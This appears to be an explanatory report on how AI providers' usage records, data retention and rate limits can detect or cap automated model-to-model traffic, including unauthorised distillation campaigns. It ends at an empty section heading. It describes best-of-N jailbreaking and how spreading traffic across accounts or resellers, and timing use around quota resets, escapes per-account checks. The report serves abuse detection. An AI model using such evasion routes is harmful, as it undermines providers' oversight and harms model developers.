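# Usage metering and quotas as tools for detecting automated model-to-model traffic

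## What model-to-model traffic is and who can see it

Companies that sell access to AI language models meter usage by counting what each request consumes and charging it to an account, which is the person or organisation that pays and whose use the company can cap. They count in tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. For each request, the provider keeps a usage record of the account, key, model, time and tokens. Providers also set quotas, which are caps on an account's use by rate, total or money spent. A rate limit is a quota on requests or tokens per unit of time.

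Model-to-model traffic means requests to a model that are written by another AI system, or whose answers go straight to another AI system. Providers built usage metering and quotas to bill customers and share out computing capacity, at a time when most requests came from a person typing or from a simple program. Many now come from other AI systems. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models behind one interface, and describes users who increasingly use models as parts of larger automated systems.

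Some model-to-model traffic is ordinary business and some breaks the provider's rules. Every provider already counts and caps usage. The questions are whether usage records can detect this traffic, whether quotas can limit it even when it goes undetected, and whether either can distinguish a person from a program. A detector's mistakes matter as much as its successes. If its false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent, a provider with a million honest accounts would flag 10,000 of them.

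### The path of a request

The simplest path a request can take starts in a chat application. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A person signs in, and the service opens a session or issues an access token (a credential, unrelated to the tokens on the bill). The person types a prompt, and the application sends it to the provider's server with the credential. The server checks the credential, finds the account behind it, and looks up what that account may do and how much of its quota remains. The request goes to the model only after these checks. The server then returns the answer, whole or in pieces, and the provider records the usage against the account.

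Software that developers write for themselves calls the provider's API, the interface through which one program uses another, instead of going through the chat application. It sends an API key instead of logging in. The key is a secret string that identifies the account to charge. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, a key identifies the calling project, meaning the application or site, but not the individual user. It also doesn't prove that the project's owner sent the request, because anyone who steals a key can use it until the owner revokes or replaces it, and the provider will record the thief's requests under the owner's name.

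If a company runs a tutoring application for 10,000 pupils on one API key, the provider sees one very busy account. It can tell the pupils apart only if the company labels them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a stable identifier for the end user to each request, such as a scrambled e-mail address, so that OpenAI can block one misbehaving user without blocking the whole organisation. But the identifier is "recommended but not required", and the developer chooses it. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes a similar optional field that accepts any string. Because the customer assigns these labels, it can give one to an agent as easily as to a pupil.

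Some requests reach a model through a reseller, a service that forwards its customers' requests using its own accounts. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption does not hide a request from the reseller, because it protects only the connections on either side and the reseller decrypts the request in between. The reseller can read the text, alter the instructions, pick a different model or edit the answer. The customer sees the answer and an account balance, but usually cannot see what the reseller forwarded. The model's provider sees the forwarded request under the reseller's account and key, and learns of the customer only if the reseller passes on a label. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* documents a field for such a label in the company's own gateway.

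Even the token counts can differ between a reseller's records and the provider's. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official APIs, and five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. One of the five, where the researchers could check the balance, charged them for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether that reseller had added hidden text, which the provider would also have counted, or had only changed the number. The sample was not random, so five in 20 is not an estimate for the whole trade, but it does show that an investigator who has only a reseller's records cannot assume they match the provider's.

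Resellers also differ in how openly they work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses "shadow API" only for services that sell indirect access to proprietary models on their own credentials or credits, get around the provider's regional restrictions, and do not publish the route their requests take. A documented router such as OpenRouter falls outside the definition. OpenRouter's records are informative even without any text. Aubakirova and colleagues studied them using timing, model names, token counts and a few technical fields, with no access to prompts. For geography they used the billing country, because locations derived from network addresses are typically imprecise or anonymised. They acknowledge that a large firm may bill activity from several regions to one place.

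When a cloud platform sells another company's model, what the developer sees depends on the contract. For example, three large clouds sell Anthropic's Claude models on different terms.

The model's developer sees least on Amazon's platform, Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon controls, so the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that an automatic classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, Amazon stores only the flagged traffic. For Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps no text, whatever the customer's settings, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The usage record is therefore most of what anyone can examine afterwards for that model.

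Google Cloud also logs prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, but the customer must agree to share them with Anthropic before using the model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft handles login and billing, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, with an option for Anthropic to keep no prompts after responding. OpenAI, however, has no access to prompts sent to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts itself on Azure, according to Microsoft's *Data privacy*.

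A customer who uses Claude through all three clouds and Anthropic's own API leaves four sets of records, and Anthropic cannot read all of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes reseller networks that spread their traffic across the company's API and third-party clouds.

### Four kinds of model-to-model traffic

Much of the traffic between models comes from agents that call other agents. An agent is a model run in a loop that chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. It can hand part of a job to a second agent, whose model then receives a request that no person wrote. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recorded teams of agents working on 150 shared tasks in ten categories, with two ways of coordinating the team on each task, and kept 3,970 captures of their encrypted traffic. The number of coordination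 rounds, the size of requests and answers, and the amount of tool activity between calls all varied with the category of task. This gives good reason to expect that agent traffic has no single pattern to look for. However, all the agents ran on one small model on the researchers' own machine, so the experiment cannot show what a commercial provider's records would look like.

Developers also use one model to grade another model's answers. The request contains the answer and a scoring rubric, and the grading model returns a score. Sometimes a person reads the scores to compare two products. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, the scores are used directly to train the other model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Claude for this purpose without permission. A firm that tests its own customer-service assistant every night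 would send requests in much the same form.

The model-to-model traffic that has drawn the most attention is used for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, stores the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability for much less than it would cost to develop independently. The method is routine and, when authorised, legitimate. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distillation without permission, as in the campaigns that Anthropic attributed in February 2026 to three Chinese laboratories, which involved some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt rarely shows whether it is part of authorised or unauthorised distillation. Anthropic published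 an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and says that it may look harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.

Finally, an agent can use a chat application made for people, either openly, as a browser assistant that types a question for its owner, or through software that turns the chat product into a makeshift API. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that did the latter, using free access to 64 services. They cite one that connected the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to programming tools. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 57 restricted automated access. Their count covers projects rather than requests, and the user of such a connection may well be a person, so it shows that the route exists but not how many AI systems use it. The provider's records of this traffic show a login to a consumer product,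 where it would most expect a human user.

### Automated requests and requests from models

An automated request is one that software sends without a person composing or triggering that particular request. This is not the same as model-to-model traffic, though people often confuse the two.

Suppose a script runs every night at two o'clock, feeds the day's invoices to a model and files the summaries for a bookkeeper. Every request is automated, but no second AI system is involved. A programmer wrote the instruction, suppliers wrote the invoices, and the bookkeeper reads the summaries. A provider that flagged every account with regular night-time usage would flag this firm, even though none of its traffic is between models.

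Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test and leaves it to work, and the agent's work takes 40 requests. The first contains the developer's own instruction, so it is neither automated nor model-to-model. Another 34 return tool output to the agent's own model; these are automated but involve no other AI system. The remaining five carry instructions the agent wrote for other agents, so they are both automated and model-to-model. All 40 result from one person's decision and can arrive under one key within a few minutes.

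Conversely, a person can send model-written text by hand, for example by copying a draft from one chatbot and pasting it into another for criticism.

The channel a request comes through, application or API, does not reliably show whether a person or a program sent it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined a similar distinction on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents post jobs for human workers. The site's server gives each poster an identifier that depends on the type of login: web browser, API key, or a connector built for agents. Of 303 jobs, 99 came through the key or the connector. They do not call those 99 the work of AI, because a person can use an API key directly. They treat the figure as a lower bound on programmatic posting, because a program that drives a browser receives the same identifier as a human visitor.

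Besides the channel, providers can examine the client fingerprint, the technical traits of a connection that indicate which software made it. These traits don't establish who or what composed the request. Asking the sender is no better, judging by the same marketplace. Its records have a separate field for the type of poster, and 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 from the key and the connector, were recorded as "human".

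## What a usage record contains

A provider builds the usage record while it serves a request, then adds the figures to the totals on an invoice. At the tutoring company with 10,000 pupils on one API key, for example, a pupil might ask about photosynthesis. The company's application sends the question to the model along with its own instructions and a textbook chapter.

### From request to invoice

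The server first finds the account to charge. At Anthropic, the API key identifies a workspace, a subdivision of the account that a customer might set up for one product or team. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each response includes the workspace's identifier, so the customer can check which workspace the request counted toward.

The record next gives the token count. Anthropic estimates the input when the request starts, corrects the estimate while the request runs, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. Suppose the instructions and the chapter come to 10,000 tokens and the question to 200. Every pupil's request opens with the same 10,000 tokens, so the company can have the provider cache them. The provider keeps the results of processing them for a while and reuses those results for the next pupil at a lower price. The model replies with 600 tokens, of which 350 are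 reasoning, the working that some models write before they answer, and 250 are the answer.

The company receives the counts with the answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026 and found that all four report usage for each request. Anthropic gives separate figures for fresh input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, output, and the part of the output that is reasoning. OpenAI also reports reasoning tokens, Google returns similar figures, and Amazon passes on the model developer's counts alongside its own billing data.

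Each count has its own price. With the prices assumed here for illustration, the pupil's question costs 2.1 cents.

| Type of token | Count | Assumed price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.005 |
| Fresh input | 200 | $5.00 | $0.001 |
| Output, including reasoning | 600 | $25.00 | $0.015 |
| Total | 10,800 | | $0.021 |

Without the cache, the company would pay full price for all 10,200 input tokens, for a total of 6.6 cents. According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, requests cost half as much in a batch, which the provider processes later instead of answering at once. A reader can therefore learn little about a request from its charge alone. For example, a request with 3,200 tokens of fresh input and a 200-token answer would also cost 2.1 cents.

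Providers also use the same name for different token counts. In Anthropic's response, `input_tokens` excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, so it would be 200 for this question. In OpenAI's *Usage*, `input_tokens` includes cached tokens, so it would be 10,200. An investigator who compared the two figures directly would think one pupil had sent 51 times as much text as the other.

The provider stores the counts and reports them to the customer as totals. OpenAI gives totals of requests and tokens, which the customer can split by project, user, key or model. Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* describes token totals for each minute, hour or day, with similar splits. Anthropic says these figures usually appear within five minutes of the request. Its separate cost report gives only daily figures. That report includes charges for running code on Anthropic's servers, which the usage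 report omits, but leaves out Priority Tier, one of the company's classes of service.

A sample billing line from Anthropic gives a date, a workspace, a model, the description "Input Tokens" and an amount of about $1.24. At the $5 price assumed above, that would buy roughly 248,000 tokens. They could come from two requests, each with a long document attached, or from 1,240 questions as short as the pupil's.

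### What each field reveals about the caller

The size of the input depends mostly on what the customer's software attaches. The pupil typed 200 tokens and the provider counted 10,200, so a long input does not show that a program wrote the question. Anthropic separates requests that use up to 200,000 tokens of context from those that use more, up to a million. Even an input of 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words, can come from a person who attached a long document.

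Output counts are a weak clue to what a model is being used for. Thousands of very short outputs could come from a model grading another model's answers, or from a shop using a model to sort customers' emails into categories.

Cached tokens show that requests share the same opening, which suggests that software is filling in a template. This is weak evidence of anything unusual. Anthropic advises customers to cache instructions, long documents, tool definitions and conversation history, so an ordinary chat application can also produce high counts. Anthropic counts tokens stored for five minutes separately from those stored for an hour, and OpenAI does the same for 30 minutes and 12 hours. The storage period adds a little information, since a customer who chooses the longer one presumably expects to send the same text again after a break.

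The number of reasoning tokens depends on the question and on the customer's settings. Ansari notes that Google offers four levels of thinking for its Gemini 3 models. The count is therefore a better guide to the task than to the caller. It is also lost when usage is totalled, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage totals have a field for reasoning. The pupil's 250-token answer and 350 tokens of reasoning appear in the totals as 600 output tokens.

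Some fields give more direct evidence of who or what sent a request. Anthropic has separate fields for user accounts and service accounts, which are identities that customers create for software. But these fields depend on how the sender logged in, and both are empty when a request uses an ordinary API key, as the tutoring company's requests do. The key field is empty for requests from the playground, a page where developers try out prompts by hand, so an empty key field is a modest sign that a person typed the request.

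Both companies also label some agents. OpenAI can split usage by source, with one label for its Agents API and "unlabeled" for everything else. It warns that "unlabeled" includes unknown origins and does not mean the customer called the model directly. Anthropic reports some sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, under a service account that Anthropic manages. These labels identify agents that run on the provider's own product. An agent that customers build and run on their own computers would normally look like any other user of the key.

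The batch label is clearer evidence of automation. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and nobody is waiting at a screen for the replies. But a company testing its own chatbot overnight has as much reason to use a batch as a laboratory collecting answers for distillation.

### Three layers of evidence

A provider holds three kinds of data. Billing totals are sums of requests, tokens or money over a period. Request metadata describes individual requests without their content. It consists of the time, key, model, token counts, network address and client fingerprint. The third kind is the text of the prompts and answers. OpenAI's data terms similarly define "system data" to include account details, metadata, usage statistics and billing information, but exclude anything that contains the customer's content.

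Billing totals are enough to detect a change in volume and enforce a monthly spending cap. If a key that normally costs $20 a day costs $2,000, the owner should investigate, because the key may have been stolen. Totals reveal much less about how the requests arrived.

OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* gives an example from January 2025 in which a single total covers 470 requests over about six and a half hours, with 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens. The fields for key, user, project and model are empty because the query did not ask to split the total by them. On average, a request had 300 input tokens and 21 output tokens, and one arrived about every 50 seconds. But a burst of 470 requests in five minutes would produce the same total as a script that sent one request every 50 seconds. The total also doesn't show whether every request had about 300 input tokens or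 469 had 100 each and one had 94,301.

Adding requests together discards their order, the gaps between them, the spread of their sizes, and the link between each input and its output. Even the average size cannot be calculated from Anthropic's usage report, because it has no count of requests to the model. Totals for shorter periods preserve some of the timing. A script that sends one request a minute all day and a school that sends 1,440 requests in a single hour have the same daily count but different hourly counts. But 24 requests sent together and 24 spread evenly across a minute produce the same per-minute total. The provider can check the individual entries for as long as it keeps them, but a customer, auditor or regulator who receives only totals cannot.

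Questions about timing therefore need request metadata, and so does linking accounts, for example by a shared network address or matching request times. The network address doesn't distinguish between users when a company's server stands between them and the provider. The tutoring company's 10,000 pupils all appear to connect from the company's machines. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, organisations with a zero-retention agreement must send requests through their own servers rather than directly from a browser.

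An investigator usually needs the text of the requests to find out what they are for. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. Metadata might show hundreds of requests of similar length, but an honest test run would look much the same. The difference is in the wording, and an investigator can see it only by comparing many prompts. The same is true of distillation prompts such as Anthropic's data-analyst example.

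Providers can compare text without keeping it, but only in limited ways. Anthropic has a diagnostic feature that briefly stores hashes, short codes computed from text, along with estimated token counts, to compare one request with the next. A hash can confirm that two passages are identical, but changing a single word changes the hash, so exact matching would miss the small variations that make best-of-N jailbreaking work. Providers can also run a classifier on each request and keep only its verdict. The verdict takes up little space and reveals little about the customer's business, but nobody can use it later to check for anything the classifier did not test for at the time.

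### How long the evidence lasts

Providers usually delete the text of prompts and answers before the rest of a usage record. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, are kept for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Anthropic's terms are less clear. *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as it stood in June 2026, promised API customers that the company would delete inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its newer API documentation says it does not retain conversation text by default, except for its most capable models. Under either version, an investigator should not expect to find text from ordinary conversations after a month. But if Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation as a violation, the company may keep the text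 for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

Google kept abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days as standard and for 60 days for designated models, including Claude Fable, according to documentation that Ansari archived in May 2026. Google Cloud later gave a figure of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, so the terms for that model have probably changed. Amazon keeps the text of Claude traffic for up to 30 days or not at all, depending on the model. Customers can also get request logs through CloudTrail, Amazon's audit service.

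Usage totals can be kept longer than the text of the prompts they count. Anthropic's *Get Token Usage Over Time* lets Enterprise customers request figures up to 365 days old, though none from before January 2026. Suppose an account sends 1,000 prompts a day for 90 days, and the provider deletes text after 30 days. On the last day, the totals cover all 90,000 prompts, but the provider can read only the most recent 30,000. The provider could therefore know the full volume of a slow campaign after losing much of the text that would help show its purpose.

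Customers with sensitive data can ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts and answers after responding. The usage record then loses most of its text but keeps most of its other data. OpenAI excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs under such an agreement, but it does not count usage and billing data as customer content. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review. Under its own zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years.

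Zero-retention agreements also exclude some of the features that automated systems use most. Anthropic's exclude batches, which it has to store for later processing and keeps for 29 days, and hosted agents, whose transcripts it keeps until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's exclude batches and its Agents API. Whether the text of otherwise identical requests is kept can therefore depend on which feature the customer used.

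Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of conversation retention for its strongest models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability) on every platform that offers them. Anthropic argues that some attacks show up only across many requests, so its systems need to analyse prompts and answers together. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log records each access. A customer with a zero-retention agreement can accept the 30-day rule in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

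OpenAI has looked for a way to examine several requests together without holding readable text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's data-logging requirement with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was then testing with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its earlier checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Under the new system, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

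By November 2026, OpenAI listed the system among its standard data controls. It had also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention, with written notice, from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store text that its classifiers flag and have staff review it.

Private Safety Processing could recover some of the evidence that zero retention removes, at least within one customer's traffic. Recovering it is harder when an operator spreads traffic over several customers' accounts. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that call for wider context, but does not explain in its announcement how automated checks would combine text that separate customers store on their own machines.

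## How quotas work and how much traffic they allow

Providers enforce quotas as requests arrive, so quotas limit an account's traffic even if nobody examines its usage records. The amount of traffic allowed depends on how the provider counts usage and which quota the account reaches first.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. A "token" here is a permit to send something, not one of the text tokens on the bill, so "permit" is clearer. The server keeps a bucket of permits for each account. Each bucket holds up to *b* permits and gains permits at a steady rate, *r*, until it is full.

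The server stores only two numbers, the bucket's level and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, it takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the time since the last update by *r* and adds the result to the level. If the total exceeds *b*, it sets the level to *b*.
2. It compares the level with the cost of the request. Under a quota on requests, each request costs one permit. Under a quota on tokens, it costs one permit for each text token.
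3. If the level covers the cost, the server subtracts the cost and passes the request to the model. Otherwise it leaves the level alone and returns an error, often with the number of seconds to wait.

Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute and the bucket holds 50 permits. If the bucket is full, a program can send 50 requests at once, but then has to wait 1.2 seconds for each further permit. It can therefore send 100 requests in the first minute and 50 in every later minute.

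The same reasoning gives the general bound. At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and it gains at most *rT* more during the period. The server never lets the level fall below zero, so the account can spend at most *b* + *rT* permits. It reaches that figure only if it starts with a full bucket and uses every permit before the period ends.

Anthropic does not give the value of *b* in its documentation. Morph, a software vendor, describes a capacity equal to the per-minute limit, as in the example. But Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one per second, which would mean a much smaller bucket.

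Quotas on output tokens complicate the third step, because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. In October 2025, Anthropic counted an estimate towards the limit at the start, based on the maximum length the customer had set, and corrected it at the end. It has since switched to a running count. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum length the customer set and an estimate of the tokens in the request, so a customer who allows for long answers but receives short ones reaches the limit sooner. OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a refused request prolongs its wait.

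### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window is simpler. The server counts requests from the start of each minute, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count when the next minute begins. An account limited to 50 requests a minute can send 50 just before the minute ends and another 50 just after, which is twice the limit within a second or two.

The table gives the most that an account can send under each method with a limit of 50 requests a minute.

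| Period | Bucket of 50 permits | Bucket of one permit | Fixed one-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 51 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| 1 day | 72,050 | 72,001 | 72,050 |

The methods allow very different amounts of traffic over two seconds but nearly the same amount over a day. The choice of method therefore matters to a provider that wants to protect its servers from sudden bursts. An estimate of how many answers an account could have collected in a month depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

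Quotas that cover longer periods often use fixed windows. Google resets its daily request quota at midnight Pacific time, so an account can use two days' allowance in the minutes around midnight if its per-minute limits permit. Anthropic's monthly spending caps reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an account can use two months' allowance around that time in the same way. Google also limits spending over a rolling window that covers the previous ten minutes. An account with a $10 limit can't spend more than that in any ten-minute period, because the window never resets.

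### Current limits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sort accounts into tiers. The figures below are from between September and December 2026. The Anthropic figures apply to Claude Opus 5.5, and the OpenAI figures apply to its Astra, Sol and Terra models. Google shows customers their per-minute limits in their accounts instead of publishing them.

| Provider and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly spending cap |
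|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |
| Google, Tier 1 | Not published | Not published | $250 |
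| Google, Tier 2 | Not published | Not published | $2,000 |
| Google, Tier 3 | Not published | Not published | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

An account moves up through the tiers as it builds a history with the provider. OpenAI moves it up when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. Google requires a linked billing account for Tier 1; $100 in payments and three days since the first successful payment for Tier 2; and $1,000 and 30 days for Tier 3. Anthropic used to require deposits of $5 to $400. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, it now assigns tiers automatically, and purchases don't move an account up. New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier, with limits below those in the table.

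These figures change quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI had five paid tiers, and an account had to pay $1,000 before its monthly limit rose to $200,000. By late November, that threshold had dropped to $500.

The limits apply to organisations or projects, so creating more API keys doesn't raise a customer's limits. OpenAI sets limits for the organisation and for each project within it, but not for individual users. Anthropic sets them for the organisation, which can set lower limits for each workspace. Google applies separate rate limits to each project, but according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, it enforces one monthly spending cap across the whole billing account.

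An account can also have separate limits for different models. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 share one limit, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. The ten output limits that Anthropic lists for the Start tier add up to 3.4 million tokens a minute, more than eight times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. Choosing where a request runs does not raise the total, because Anthropic counts requests that must stay in the United States and those that can run anywhere against the same limit.

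Cached input does not count towards Anthropic's input limits. If a fraction *h* of an account's input comes from the cache, a limit of *I* tokens a minute allows *I* / (1 − *h*) in total. In Anthropic's example, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million when 80 per cent of the input is cached. OpenAI and Google mention no such exemption in their rate-limit documentation. OpenAI estimates a request's tokens from its length in characters, which suggests that cached text counts in full.

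The exemption for cached input can mislead an investigator who compares usage with limits. With Opus 5.5 on the Start tier, the output limit would allow the tutoring company about 667 of its 600-token replies a minute. The requests for those replies would contain 6.8 million input tokens, nearly all from the cache. That total is more than three times the stated input limit but would not exceed any quota.

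Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast usage can grow. Anthropic's ramp limit is the account's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed amount, so an account with little recent usage can't jump to its full rate. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace an account needs nine increases, over two and a quarter hours, to reach about 38 million. A refusal under these rules shows the provider that traffic rose suddenly. A legitimate overnight job can also cause one, so Anthropic advises customers to start scheduled jobs slowly.

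### How many answers one account can collect

At the start of May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, which comes to 72,000 a day. It also allowed 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute on the Opus models, according to a table of the old and new limits in the trade publication VKTR.

If each answer is 1,000 tokens, the output limit allows eight answers a minute, or 11,520 a day. That is less than a sixth of what the request limit alone would allow. The input limit would reduce the number further only if prompts averaged more than 3,750 uncached tokens.

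The number of answers an account can get per minute is generally the smallest of three figures: the request limit, the input limit divided by the uncached tokens in each prompt, and the output limit divided by the tokens in each answer. Without caching, the input limit would restrict the tutoring company on that tier to about 4,200 questions a day, at 10,200 tokens each. With the textbook chapter cached, the output limit would set the maximum, at about 19,200 questions a day.

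Anthropic has raised these limits twice since then. On 6 May it increased the lowest tier's output limit for Opus from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens a minute. If the request limit stayed at 50 a minute, it became the tighter of the two and allowed 72,000 answers a day. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record a second increase on 26 June, when the company merged its tiers into Start, Build and Scale and raised the limits for its Sonnet and Haiku models to match those for Opus. An account on the Start tier can now get 400 answers a minute of 1,000 tokens each from Opus 5, or 576,000 a day, which is 50 times the figure at the start of May.

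No account on the Start tier could keep that up for long, because its spending is capped at $500 a month. Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens, so $500 buys 20 million output tokens, or 20,000 answers, even if the prompts cost nothing. At full speed, the account would reach the cap in 50 minutes and then have to wait for the next month or get a higher limit.

On the Scale tier, $200,000 buys 8 million such answers. An account could collect them in under three days at the maximum rate, or over a month at about a tenth of that rate. On both tiers, the spending cap therefore limits how many answers an account can collect in a month, and the rate limit determines how quickly it can reach that total.

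These ceilings hold whether or not the provider suspects anything. If Anthropic closes a Start account after one month, it knows the account can't have taken more than about 20,000 answers of that length from Opus 5 at the standard price. Claude Sonnet 5, which is cheaper at $10 per million output tokens, would allow 50,000.

### Subscriptions, batches and purchased capacity

Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee get usage allowances instead of being billed for each token. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance for its paid plans and stopped reducing it at peak hours for the Pro and Max plans. The weekly allowance did not change, according to the news site gentic.news.

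The two windows affect occasional and constant users differently. Suppose a session allows 100 units of work and a week allows 1,000. A person who uses up one session on each of five working days gets 500 units. If the provider doubles the session allowance, that person can get 1,000. A program that runs day and night reaches the weekly limit after ten sessions, or 50 hours, before the doubling and after 25 hours once it takes effect. The weekly allowance therefore limits a program left running, and the change in May would have let it reach that limit sooner without letting it do more work in total.

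A flat fee can also pay for traffic from software that the customer writes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max and Team plans so that customers could run their own apps and agents. This traffic is subject to the API's limits.

Batches have separate quotas, which limit how much can wait in the queue. An Anthropic account on the Start tier can have 200,000 requests waiting, and one on the Scale tier 500,000. Because a request leaves the queue when the model finishes it, the daily total depends on how fast the provider works. A queue of 200,000 allows 200,000 requests a day if they take 24 hours on average, and 1.2 million if they take four. Ramp limits do not apply to batches. The spending cap does, but batch requests are half price, so it covers twice as many answers. On the Start tier with Opus 5, that is 40,000 instead of 20,000.

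OpenAI and Google measure their batch queues in tokens. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google allows 3 million queued tokens on Tier 1 and 400 million on Tier 2. An account can qualify for Tier 2 with $100 in payments and three days of history.

Large customers can buy capacity beyond the standard tiers. OpenAI sells Scale Tier and Reserved Tier to companies that need a predictable supply, and Anthropic has offered Priority Tier in return for a spending commitment. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spending cap, and each customer arranges limits with the company's account team. Because these limits are in private contracts, outsiders can't calculate them from published figures.

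### What quotas were built for

All three companies give similar reasons for their limits. They want to share computing capacity fairly, keep their services running, prevent accidental overspending and reduce abuse. OpenAI's example of abuse is flooding the API with requests to overload it. Anthropic describes its low starting limits for new accounts as part of its defence against fraud. Google's waiting periods presumably serve the same purpose, since they give the company time to discover a bad payment.

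Anthropic's increases in May show that limits depend heavily on computing capacity. It announced them together with a deal for all the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts, and said that this and other recent deals had made the higher limits possible. On the lowest tier, the input limit for Opus rose almost seventeenfold in one day. A new data centre would not have been a reason to raise a limit meant to separate people from programs.

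Limits on new accounts do little against a stolen key, because the thief gets the limits of the stolen key's account. A thief with a key from a Scale tier account could run up $200,000 in charges in a month unless the owner had set a lower cap, which both Anthropic and OpenAI allow. OpenAI also offers spending alerts, but these don't stop the traffic.

Providers also can't lower the standard limits until large-scale copying becomes impractical, because honest customers need the same capacity. If each of the tutoring company's 10,000 pupils asks 20 questions a month at 2.1 cents each, the company spends $4,200 a month. That exceeds the cap on Anthropic's Build tier, so the company needs the Scale tier, where it uses about 2 per cent of the cap. The remaining $195,800 of the cap would pay for 7.8 million more answers of 1,000 tokens from Opus 5, and no standard quota would stop someone at the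 company from collecting them.

OpenAI advises developers to set limits for their own users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. The tutoring company could do this because it knows which pupil sent each question.

A quota therefore limits an account, which may serve many users or be one of several run by the same operator. The company's pupils all draw on one bucket, while an operator who spreads requests over *n* accounts with the same limits can send up to *n*(*b* + *rT*) in a period *T*. The server checks each request against the limits of the account that sent it, so these checks can't reveal that one operator controls several accounts.

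## Signs of automation in one account's usage

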